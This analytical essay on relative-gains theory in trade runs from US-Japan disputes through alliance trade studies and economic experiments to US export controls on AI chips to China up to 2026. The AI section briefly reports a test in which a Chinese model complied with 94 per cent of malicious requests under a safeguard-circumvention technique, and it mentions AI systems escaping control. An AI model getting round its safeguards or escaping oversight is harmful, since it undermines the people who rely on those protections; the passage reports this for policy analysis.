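American companies had their own reasons to present Japan as a danger. Latham (1996), in *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare?*, argues that many trade disputes began when firms that had neglected the Japanese market asked the government to make up for this. On this view, they talked about national position to win support.

The pattern of American protection largely supports him. Kunkel (1998), in *Realism and Postwar US Trade Policy*, points out that a government anxious to stay ahead in technology would be expected to protect advanced industries. In 1993 American non-tariff barriers were most common in textiles and clothing, where they affected about 70 per cent of products, and in basic metals such as steel, where they affected 57 per cent. The figure for manufacturing as a whole was 25 per cent. In 21 industries with special protection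 around 1990, wages averaged about 30 per cent less than in the rest of manufacturing. These industries were politically influential employers, but they would hardly decide a contest with Japan. Machine tools were an exception, with above-average wages and protection equivalent to a tariff of about 47 per cent.

The form of protection supports the same conclusion. Ito, in *U.S. Political Pressure and Economic Liberalization in East Asia*, distinguishes three kinds of American pressure on Japan. The oldest consisted of "voluntary" limits on Japanese exports. In the later Structural Impediments Initiative talks, the United States sought changes inside Japan that would also benefit Japanese consumers, and in the Super 301 cases it sought gains for itself alone. Export limits suit American carmakers very well, but they make little sense for a government that minds its rival's gains. When Japan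 ships fewer cars, its manufacturers can charge more for each one and keep the difference, whereas a tariff would have brought that money to the American treasury.

Lobbying explains ordinary trade policy better than it explains the FSX, because the American firm most directly involved wanted the deal. Some complaints about Japan's markets were also legitimate. The investment figures suggest that foreigners faced real barriers, and a firm shut out of a large market suffers an absolute loss. An American government indifferent to Japan's success would therefore still have had grounds for the satellite case.

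Fear of decline is harder to separate from the fading of the Soviet threat, but it began much earlier. As Mastanduno notes, the American share of world output fell from 45 per cent in the late 1940s to 25 per cent by the late 1960s, then stayed roughly the same for twenty years. Americans noticed the decline mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, after most of it had happened. Mercatus Center's *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse* reports that American officials already viewed MITI with reverence and revulsion in the late 1970s, and Ezra Vogel's *Japan as Number One* became a bestseller in 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, so the common threat did not seem to be disappearing.

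The FSX quarrel came to a head in the spring of 1989, months before the Berlin Wall fell. The declining Soviet threat could still have influenced it, because the threat seemed to be shrinking before it vanished. The superpowers had agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, and in December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet army by half a million men. But the easing of tensions cannot have created fears that were at least ten years old.

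It may instead have changed who won the arguments in Washington. Mastanduno describes separate groups of agencies for security and economic policy in the 1970s and 1980s. When they clashed over an ally, the security agencies usually prevailed, and frustrated trade officials accused the Reagan administration of selling out American industry. In 1989 the economic agencies forced the security agencies to reopen the FSX agreement and won a say in future ones. On this reading, Commerce officials may have minded Japan's gains no more in 1989 than in 1982, but they met less resistance because the argument that the alliance must come first had become less persuasive. An analyst who observed only American policy would conclude that k had risen, even if power had simply shifted to officials whose k had always been high.

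Domestic pressure on Congress may explain part of this shift more simply. In 1988 Congress passed the trade act that contained Super 301, and it also required the Pentagon to consult Commerce about how such agreements would affect American industry. Members were responding to trade deficits and unhappy voters, and they might have done the same whatever Gorbachev did.

Other Americans rejected the distinction between economic and security interests. In *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, Borrus and Zysman (1990) argued that the debate about competitiveness had to become one about national security, because economic decline and lost technological leadership would soon weaken American power. This argument resembles mercantile realism, and it removes the usual reason to worry less about an ally's gains. A security official could once welcome Japan's growth because it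 strengthened the side opposed to Moscow, an effect that economists call a security externality. If the two countries are competing for technological leadership, Japan's gains count against the United States even while they remain allies.

### Why the quarrel eased

American pressure on Japan continued for several years after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1994 Clinton and the Japanese prime minister broke off trade talks without even a face-saving agreement, and a dispute over car parts followed in 1995. That June, during a dispute with Europe, the senior American trade official Charlene Barshefsky said that with the Cold War over, trade agreements "no longer have a security component", a remark quoted by Mastanduno. Heginbotham and Samuels report that American officials were hinting for the first time that the alliance with Japan depended on Japanese good faith in economic bargaining.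 These events are consistent with what the shared-threat hypothesis predicts.

The United States then eased its pressure on Japan over trade. At a summit in April 1996, Clinton played down trade, resisted demands from American companies and concentrated on the alliance. Japan had made no major concession, and MITI was refusing even to negotiate about semiconductors and photographic film. The Pentagon had already stopped reducing its forces in the region and planned to keep about 100,000 troops there.

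The Soviet collapse alone cannot explain both American pressure on Japan in 1994 and American restraint in 1996, because it preceded both. The change was partly economic. Japan's stock and property markets had collapsed at the start of the decade, and between 1990 and 1998 its economy grew by 9 per cent while the American economy grew by 27 per cent. Mastanduno argues that belief in a renewed American lead made it easier for the United States to put security before trade.

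Under Grieco's formula, this could happen even if Americans minded Japan's gains as much as before. With k at 2, officials would reject an arrangement that brought the United States 3 units and Japan 5, as state A did. If they came to think that Japan's troubled firms would gain only 3.5 from it, the arrangement would be worth 3 − 2 × 0.5, or 2, and they would accept.

But a crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme in 1994 and Chinese threats against Taiwan in early 1996 had also raised the possibility of an Asian war in which Americans would die while Japan stayed out. Mastanduno thinks that such a war could have destroyed the alliance, and that Clinton's officials wanted to reduce economic friction with Japan before the alliance was tested. That explanation fits the shared-threat hypothesis well, since the allies' quarrel faded as they came to face new shared threats.

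The dates slightly favour the security explanation. Japan's slump was under way by 1992, yet American pressure peaked in 1994 and 1995, and the summit came only weeks after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. But Americans had been slow to notice their decline, and may have been as slow to notice that it had stopped.

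## What trade records and experiments show, 1989 to 2026

The quarrel between the United States and Japan involved only one pair of allies, and its causes are hard to separate. Trade statistics cover many pairs of states over a century or more. Experiments involve only students and private citizens, but an experimenter can change one circumstance and hold the rest constant.

### Trade with allies and trade with adversaries

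Joanne Gowa, an American political scientist, explained why alliances should affect trade in a 1989 article and in her 1994 book *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade*. Her theory is based on security externalities, which are the effects of trade on military power. One such effect had once let American officials welcome Japan's growth. Firms that trade abroad have no reason to consider these effects, but a government that cares about security does. It should therefore favour trade with allies, even if trade with adversaries is just as profitable.

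Mearsheimer's argument about a common enemy implied that A benefits from part of each unit B gains. In Gowa's theory this effect, *e*, can also be negative. Without k, the trade agreement is worth 3 + 5*e* to A. If B is an ally and *e* is 0.4, A values the agreement at 5. If B is an adversary and *e* is −0.4, A values it at 1, and A refuses it once *e* falls below −0.6. A minds everything that an adversary gains, not only the gap between the two gains as in Grieco's model.

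Gowa's theory also gives large economies a reason not to impose tariffs on their allies. A big importer can use a tariff to push down the price of what it buys, at its supplier's expense, but if all big importers do this they all lose. Free trade among large states therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma. When the supplier is an ally, making it poorer also weakens the importer's own side.

Gowa expected alliances to matter most when the world has two great powers. During the Cold War, Britain and West Germany had no real alternative to the American alliance, so the United States could expect to benefit from their strength for decades. Before 1914, allies could switch sides. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary when the First World War began, but declared war on Austria-Hungary within a year. Suppose each unit B gains adds 0.4 to A's security while B is an ally and subtracts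 0.4 if B changes sides. If A is 95 per cent sure B will stay an ally, the agreement is worth 4.8 to A, compared with 3 from a neutral partner. If A is only 60 per cent sure, it is worth 3.4, only slightly more than with a neutral partner.

In 1993 Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested both predictions on trade among seven leading powers (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States) in selected years from 1905 to 1985. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and found that allies traded more than it predicted. The effect was large and statistically significant, and it was stronger in the years with two great powers than in the earlier years with several.

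The sample makes the stronger effect hard to interpret. Seven states form 21 pairs, and after West Germany joined NATO in 1955, 11 of these pairs were allies. Six of the other ten included the Soviet Union. The West restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet Union, as Gowa's theory predicts, but a planned economy would probably have traded little with the West anyway. The last four pairs matched Japan with a West European country, and European governments had commercial reasons to keep Japanese goods out. The data also contain only one period with two great powers, so tariff cuts among Western countries after 1945 could explain part of the difference.

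Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, noted that earlier studies disagreed on whether alliances raise trade, and proposed an explanation centred on defence pacts, which oblige members to fight for one another. Distinguishing these pacts from other alliances makes sense under Gowa's theory, because a state whose ally has promised only to stay neutral has no claim on the soldiers that the ally's extra income pays for.

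### Why rivals keep trading

If security externalities governed trade, states should cut trade with each other well before they go to war. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, examined Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative gains are not very important when there are several great powers. Britain and Germany had been racing to build battleships since the turn of the century, yet by 1913 Britain was Germany's best customer. British politicians who wanted tariffs lost the 1906 election heavily. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until the summer of 1941, four years into Japan's war in China.

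Liberman gave several reasons why a state might let a dangerous rival profit. Where alliances shift easily, cutting economic ties is unlikely to make a state safer, since it cannot be sure who its enemies will be. He also thought the relative gains from trade were likely to be small between the countries that most threatened each other. Economic conflict can also make a threat worse, as when Japan attacked the United States within months of losing its American oil.

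Both of these trading relationships ended in war, so a realist could reply that the two governments should have worried more. That would be a fair criticism of their judgement, but a realist who made it would be giving up the claim that anarchy leads states to guard their relative position. A stronger reply is that British governments may have left trade alone because they believed in free trade and feared the voters, much as the Bush administration's economic beliefs kept it from financing high-definition television. In that case, officials could have minded Germany's gains a great deal without acting on them.

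Liberman also argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the pursuit of relative gains because they did not separate policies meant to protect security from policies meant to increase income. This criticism applies to some of the Tokyo Round disputes and to the American demand that Japan buy satellites. He predicted that concerns about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, largely because he expected there to be several great powers. His prediction is therefore less reassuring about a world in which two states are far ahead of the rest.

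Some states have kept trading with each other while at war. *Sleeping with the Enemy*, a statistical study of seven pairs of states since 1870, compared trade before, during and after their wars. In most cases war had no statistically significant effect on trade, although it sometimes caused a temporary decline. The sample is small, and a real fall in trade could fail to reach significance in a short run of figures. The finding still matters because governments should be most likely to cut off a rival's gains from trade when they are at war with it.

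The book *Trade in War* explains trade between belligerents by looking at products rather than countries. A government considers how quickly the enemy could turn its gains from a product into military strength, and how much revenue it would itself lose by stopping the trade.

| | Enemy can convert its gains quickly | Enemy converts its gains slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping would cost a lot of revenue** | Trade continues, to protect the state's long-term security | Trade continues, for both reasons |
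| **Stopping would cost little revenue** | Trade stops | Trade continues, because the gains cannot reach the battlefield in time |

On this account, a government forbids trade in only one of the four cases. What counts as quick depends on how long the war will last, since a product that takes three years to strengthen an army is harmless in a war expected to end in six months. In peacetime, a government has to guess both when a war might begin and how long it would last.

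Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, pointed out that the relative-gains argument ignores a state's ability to arm in response to a threat. This objection does not depend on slow conversion. State A earns 3 from the agreement and can spend some of that on its own forces. It needs to match only the part of B's 5 that B spends on arms. The table shows this calculation for the trade agreement, first assuming that one unit of A's spending offsets one unit of B's, then assuming that A needs two units to offset one.

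| Share of its gain that B spends on arms | B's extra arms | What A keeps if it matches them one for one | What A keeps if it needs two units for each of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 10 per cent | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 30 per cent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 60 per cent | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Most governments in peacetime spend well under a tenth of national income on their armed forces. If B spends the same share of its gain from trade on its military, A can match the increase and still be better off. Morrow concluded that the division of benefits matters only when states put a large fraction of their gains into the military. The earlier example based on Powell's model left out A's option to raise its military spending in response, since it made each side's chance of victory depend on total output.

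Morrow's argument is strong for ordinary goods. It is weaker where A cannot see what B is building, where B can use its new weapons before A has matched them, or where the gain is knowledge that A cannot buy. In these cases, how fast B can turn its gains into weapons does matter, because A's ability to arm helps only if A has time to do it.

Trade can also change how much states want to arm. *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two countries in conflict over productive resources. In the model, trade reduces each country's incentive to arm if the other's level of arming is held fixed. Countries with similar mixes of resources waste less on the conflict when they open trade. But if their resources differ enough, one of them may arm more than before, and trade need not leave both better off. This exception matters because differences in resources are also a common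 reason for trading.

### Giving up money to stay ahead

Trade records seldom show why governments acted as they did. Laboratory games are simpler because the players cannot attack one another and have no lobbies to satisfy. Between 1959 and 1962, the American researchers Alvin Scodel and J. Sayer Minas and their colleagues ran some of the earliest such games. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay on their work, highlights one they called Game H4, in which nobody can gain by refusing to cooperate.

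| | Other player cooperates | Other player competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 4 each | Player gets 1, other gets 3 |
| **Player competes** | Player gets 3, other gets 1 | 0 each |

Competing lowers a player's own payoff by 1, whatever the other does, and lowers the other player's by 3, so a player who wanted only money would always cooperate. At least one player competed in 72 per cent of plays. If the two players chose independently and were equally likely to compete, each competed a little under half the time.

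Grieco's formula would predict this for anyone with k above 0.5. Such a player prefers 3 against 1 to 4 against 4, and 0 against 0 to 1 against 3. But a player who dislikes being behind and takes no pleasure in being ahead, as Grieco's "defensive" states are supposed to, would behave differently. The essay models this player by subtracting α for each unit the player is behind. When α is 1, cooperating with someone who competes is worth 1 − 2, or −1, so competing, which is worth 0, is better. Cooperating with someone who cooperates is still better than competing, since it is worth 4 rather than 3. H4 has become a Stag Hunt, in which the player should cooperate if the other is at least 50% likely to do so. When α is 2, the threshold rises to 75%. Two defensive players could therefore lose an excellent deal because they mistrust each other, even though neither wants to get ahead.

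The 72 per cent figure may overstate the motive. Early experimenters did not routinely check whether players understood the payoffs, and according to the essay, some players may have been confused or inattentive. Players also knew they were in a game, where it is natural to try to beat the other person. Scodel and Minas, however, thought they saw a consistent willingness to give up income for a larger lead.

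The psychologists Gu, Bohns and Leonardelli later proposed, in *Regulatory Focus and Interdependent Economic Decision-Making* (2013), that when people care about relative outcomes depends on whether they are thinking about security or growth. They describe a choice between two options. In the first, both people get $8, and in the second, the person choosing gets $10 and the other gets $12. Under Grieco's formula the second option is worth 10 − 2k, so a person prefers the first when k is above 1. They expected that putting people in a cautious frame of mind would make them more likely to choose the first option.

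In Gu and colleagues' first study, 184 students at the University of Toronto wrote about an academic goal. Some were randomly assigned to write about the obstacles they would avoid, and others about the helpful steps they would take. The students then made 24 choices between pairs of payoffs to themselves and another person. A focus on security made people more concerned with relative outcomes, and a focus on growth made them more concerned with absolute ones, whether they were selfish or generous by disposition. In another study, people focused on security were more likely to reject an offer that would have left them richer but worse off than the person making it. The researchers attributed these rejections to a concern with status.

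They counted both doing better than the other person and being equal to them as relative aims. Someone who wants equality will turn down a lead as well as a deficit. The results therefore support the view that anxious people care how their outcome compares with the other person's, but not that all of them want to do better.

In a later chapter, *Security Seeking in a Regulatory Focus Whodunit*, Leonardelli, Bohns and Gu (2015) argued that giving up money to avoid falling behind can be a rational way to seek safety. Neorealists say something similar about states, but the argument creates a difficulty for the shared-threat hypothesis. A common danger ought to make people think about security. If that makes them mind relative outcomes more, allies should watch each other's gains most closely while the enemy is strong and relax when it collapses, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

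One way to reconcile the two is to ask whom people compare themselves with. Soldiers from two allied armies may think of themselves as one side and measure their strength against the enemy's, whereas the students in Toronto could compare themselves only with the other participant. Leonardelli and colleagues also expected the effects of security seeking to depend on whether it arose from events that affect a whole community. A direct test would put two partners under a common threat and then remove it, which the Toronto experiment did not do.

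### Surveys about trade with rivals

In a survey experiment reported in *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, whether they would support a trade agreement that brought small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. He randomly named the other country as Russia, China, Japan or Canada. Respondents were more willing to accept the unequal deal with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. They were not simply applying Cold War categories, since Russia had long been the enemy and Japan was an ally. Japan's government had likewise worried more about the United States, its ally, than about China.

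The American share was small in every version, so this comparison cannot separate dislike of the gap from dislike of the partner. In a 2001 experiment with twelve scenarios, Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro had varied the division of gains and whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, rich or poor. Americans favoured trade restrictions most when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy. A rich enemy can presumably do more with its gains, so the result fits the idea that people consider how a lead could be used.

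Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, found no concern about relative gains in the average American. In December 2013 they described a trade policy to 2,350 people drawn from a national random sample. One group read that Americans would gain jobs and the partner country would lose them, another read the reverse, and a third read that both would gain. The number of jobs gained or lost ranged from one to a thousand. Support was 69 per cent higher when Americans gained jobs than when they lost them. But as long as Americans gained, whether the partner country also gained made no detectable difference. Average support on a four-point scale was 2.78 in one condition and 2.74 in the other.

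The average hid differences linked to two attitudes that Mutz and Kim had measured months earlier. The first was social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality. People who scored above the median preferred the policy that hurt the partner country, while those below it preferred the policy that helped both countries. The second was the belief, held by half the sample, that trade helps one country's employment at the expense of the other's. People who held this belief also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. After controlling for social dominance, the belief lowered the odds of a more favourable answer to the policy that helped both countries, compared with the one that hurt the partner, by about 44 per cent.

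Some of Mutz and Kim's respondents may have been thinking only about American jobs. A check of their understanding showed that respondents thought the United States gained more when its partner lost jobs than when the partner gained them, although the American gain was the same. A person who makes this mistake can oppose a mutually beneficial agreement even if they care only about absolute gains.

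The design also combined a relative gain with harm to foreigners, which could have put some respondents off. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, tried to separate the two. In August 2018, with American and Chinese tariffs rising, they recruited 1,733 Americans through an online marketplace for small jobs. Some considered removing limits on imports from China or an unnamed "Country X", a change that would benefit both countries. Others considered imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and harm the foreigners. In each case, some respondents read an extra sentence that made the difference between the two countries larger. Respondents rated the proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

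| Proposal | Extra sentence | Partner | Support without it | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits, both gain | Partner gains much more than the United States | China | 4.40 | 3.69 |
| Remove limits, both gain | Partner gains much more than the United States | Country X | 4.88 | 4.59 |
| Impose limits, partner loses | Partner loses much more than the United States gains | China | 3.39 | 2.82 |
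| Impose limits, partner loses | Partner loses much more than the United States gains | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 |

The first two rows support the idea that relative gains matter, and more so with a rival. Support fell by 0.71 points when people learned that China would gain more, and by 0.29 points when the partner was an unnamed country. Chance could plausibly account for the smaller drop (p = 0.08). The difference between the two drops is also uncertain, since the published averages imply that one that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if people reacted to both partners in the same way. Even when China gained more, average support for the agreement with China stayed above the midpoint of 3, so the average respondent did not turn against it.

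The last two rows contradict a simple version of Grieco's formula. If people valued a lead as much as they minded a deficit, support should have risen when the foreigners lost more, but it fell, even when the foreigners were Chinese. Yeung and Quek attribute this to a reluctance to hurt other people, which many respondents cited. Rousseau had found that people often sought relative gains when everyone stood to gain and absolute gains when losses were at stake. Both results suggest that more people fear falling behind than want to make others worse off.

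All respondents in these surveys were American, so the results cannot show how Chinese citizens would respond to an agreement that gave the United States the larger share. There is no good reason to assume that the two publics would react alike.

### How far the results apply to governments

Players who fall behind in a laboratory game face no danger afterwards, so the games show that some people care about their rank even when the other side's lead cannot hurt them. States in Powell's model do not have this motive. The games do not show what people would do if the other side could use its lead to attack. The surveys come closer to testing this, because respondents can imagine what China might do with its gains, but the questions described jobs or citizens' welfare rather than weapons. They also kept the size of the gap vague or fixed. Researchers cannot estimate k from answers to a phrase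 like "significantly greater", because respondents never learned how many units were at stake.

Public opinion could still affect policy through elections. In the Mutz and Kim survey, older, richer and better-educated Americans were more likely to believe that one country's gain in jobs is another's loss. Governments draw many of their officials from these groups, so an official's education does not guarantee that they will avoid zero-sum thinking about trade. Social dominance, by contrast, was higher among poorly educated men.

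Governments also have advisers who calculate consequences, treaties to respect and, as in the American disputes with Japan, ministries that disagree. Even if an experiment finds a concern in a third of citizens, a cabinet may not act on it. The laboratory evidence suggests that politicians can use such concerns, but the trade records are better evidence of what governments do.

### When relative gains loom larger

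The theories and tests suggest five conditions under which a state should care more about its partner's gains. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is an adversary rather than an ally | Leading powers traded more with allies, and Americans reacted more to China's gains than to an unnamed country's. But later alliance studies disagree, and some enemies traded during wars. | Moderate |
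| The partner can turn its gains into arms | Morrow shows why gains that mostly go to civilians are tolerable. The product-by-product account in *Trade in War* fits the survival of much wartime trade. | Moderate for wartime, weaker for peacetime |
| The conversion is quick | The same wartime account depends on it, and A's ability to arm in response depends on having time. | Suggestive |
| There are few serious rivals | Alliances affected trade more with two great powers, as both Gowa and Snidal would lead one to expect, and Liberman found little concern when there were several. | Suggestive, since the data contain one Cold War |
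| War would be cheap enough to be worthwhile | Powell's model predicts it and Western Europe in the 1990s is consistent with it, but none of these trade studies or experiments varied the cost of war. | Strong in theory, barely tested |

The conditions can also offset one another. An ally's gain in a technology with immediate military uses might worry a government more than an adversary's gain in textiles. This could help explain why Americans argued over the FSX fighter while Japan gave aid to China, though mercantile realism explains the same pattern without reference to how soon a gain has military uses.

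The end of a common threat can change three of the five conditions. It can turn an ally into a rival, reduce the number of serious rivals, and lower the cost of war between the former partners. It does not by itself make gains easier or quicker to turn into arms, which depends on the technology. If B would need ten years to turn its gains into a stronger army, A has time to respond whether or not their old enemy still exists, but if B needs only a few months, A may have reason to object even while that enemy threatens them both. None of the studies followed a pair of states from a shared danger to its disappearance. Gowa and Mansfield's data stop in 1985, and each survey respondent answered about a single moment.

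## The American aim of keeping an AI lead over China, 2022 to mid-2026

The AI chip trade between the United States and China is the kind in which a state should care most about its partner's gains. The two countries are military rivals and the two leading AI powers, and their armed forces can use systems trained on the chips. Since 2022 the American government has stopped its companies from selling their best chips to China, although the companies wanted the sales.

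On 16 September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, which process and store data (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Under the older "sliding scale" policy, the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

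The effects of the two policies diverge more each year. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years. If China can always buy chips that are two generations old, it stays four years behind, and American companies regularly get something new to export. If the US government sets a fixed ceiling on what China can buy, the gap grows by a year every year. The sliding scale suits Grieco's "defensive" states, which only want to avoid falling behind, better than Sullivan's aim does. But a defensive state might also want the largest possible lead if it didn't know how large a lead would be enough.

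Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department set fixed limits on China's access to chip technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists new licence requirements for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The department would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below (a measure of how fine the circuits are). Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. The bureau said that China used these technologies to build weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that officials at a briefing on 13 October linked the controls to Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead. Scholars studying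 the Tokyo Round and the quarrels with Japan had to infer such a motive from what governments did.

### What the sellers gave up

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market before 2023. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese companies had almost 41 per cent of that market by 2025. Washington had tightened its export controls in October 2023, and in April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. It allowed those sales again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

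On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. In return, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the American government would receive 25 per cent of the revenue. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The next day Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff to collect the government's share. The payment did little to even out the gains between the two countries, because it moved money from an American company to the American government, except for whatever Nvidia could recover by charging its Chinese customers more.

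In July a Commerce official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was turning most of the chips away. In August it admitted a limited number for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad.

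The investment bank Jefferies expected the November rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. But according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the company's acting chief executive said that overall revenue would not suffer, because customers were already waiting for its newer chips. If Nvidia can sell all its chips elsewhere, the controls cost the United States little, and American developers may even get their chips sooner. The controls of October 2022 are better evidence that the government would accept a loss to hold China back, because they came almost two months before the release of ChatGPT set off the boom in demand.

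China also lost out by refusing the H200, since its developers were short of computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's. Japan had made a similar choice when it refused cheaper American car parts. But China also had a reason unrelated to rank, because Washington had cut off the H20 with little warning and could do the same with the H200.

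The Trump administration still cared about the American lead when it relaxed the controls. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts Biden's view of AI as a race the United States could lead with Trump's view of it as a race to win. One of Trump's advisers defined success as getting as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American models and chips. By that measure, selling a chip to China helps the United States, whereas by Sullivan's it reduces the lead. Grieco's "politics of metrics" therefore applies within a single government as well as between rivals.

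### The argument that a lead buys time for safety

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, makes the fullest case for a large lead. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls and has models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind because they use smuggled chips, foreign data centres and "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

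According to the paper, the United States led China by at least several months in AI models in 2026, and by far more in computing power. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

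Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. A long lead would relieve that pressure. Anthropic also thinks the United States could influence Chinese safety practices more effectively if it were well ahead.

As evidence that it matters who leads, the paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese safeguards were weaker, but they do not show that a close race makes American developers careless, as the argument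 for a lead assumes. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives some of it up. With an 18-month lead, American developers could spend six months on extra safety work and still be a year ahead. But a government that wants the largest possible lead will object to losing those six months. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, all the developers at the frontier are American, so a lead over China would still leave each of them with close rivals. The government could make all of them slow down together, and a long lead would make that easier to justify.

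In January 2025, Trump cancelled Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and six months later his administration published a plan to remove barriers to innovation (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The United States was ahead at the time but did not use its lead to be more cautious. Anthropic could answer that the lead was too short, and that its theory predicts governments will behave this way when a rival is close.

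The change of government also fits poorly with the hypothesis that rivals mind each other's gains less when they share a danger. Biden's officials took the risks of advanced AI more seriously than Trump's, yet they were stricter about selling chips to China, possibly because a hazard differs from a common enemy. A stronger West Germany made France safer when both faced the Soviet army, but a rival with more chips may be more likely to build an AI system that escapes control. A state facing that danger therefore gains from its rival's progress in alignment but may lose from the rival's progress in capabilities.

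The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, written for ChinAI about two weeks after the paper, he also argues that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. Governments might one day use devices built into chips to check compliance with an agreement, but if the controls push China towards its own chips, American officials will have less say over what those chips can report. Ding allows that the controls might still be worthwhile, but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback.

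### How quickly AI turns into power

The AI competition has few serious rivals and AI has military uses, two of the conditions that make relative gains matter more. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by former Pentagon official Colin Kahl. Anthropic notes that China's army has bought AI systems to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

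The main disagreement is over how quickly a lead in AI becomes military strength. Anthropic says a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that technologies with many uses have taken decades to spread. Armies adopted electricity gradually, and it mainly affected communications, transport and logistics rather than producing spectacular weapons. He expects AI to require similar changes in how organizations work. When three engineers at OpenAI tried to build a product without writing any code themselves, their team at one stage spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work.

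Both could be right about different uses. Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. An intelligence agency could presumably have searched for the same flaws as quickly to exploit them. A drone fleet, by contrast, also needs factories, training and supplies, which a better model does not quickly provide. Ding's historical examples are therefore least reassuring about cyberattacks, and they may become a poorer guide generally as AI does more of the work of developing and introducing new technology.

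Even if China could quickly convert an AI lead into power, the United States would not necessarily need to fear it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so on Powell's account a Chinese lead would be dangerous only if it threatened the American deterrent or let China coerce the United States without a war. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials came to believe, after the release of ChatGPT, that very capable AI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Anyone who holds all three beliefs should care a great deal about a lead of even a few months. But the United States imposed its first chip controls before ChatGPT was released, so the policy did not begin with these beliefs.

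### Whether the two countries are in the same race

Kahl thinks the idea of a single race is misleading. He expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in the most advanced models while China leads in spreading cheaper ones abroad and putting AI into machines and factories. Chan similarly told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and physical uses than about building an AI that matches humans at everything. China had about 2.03 million factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with about 394,000 in the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. But surveys of how many people and companies use AI give conflicting results about which country is ahead.

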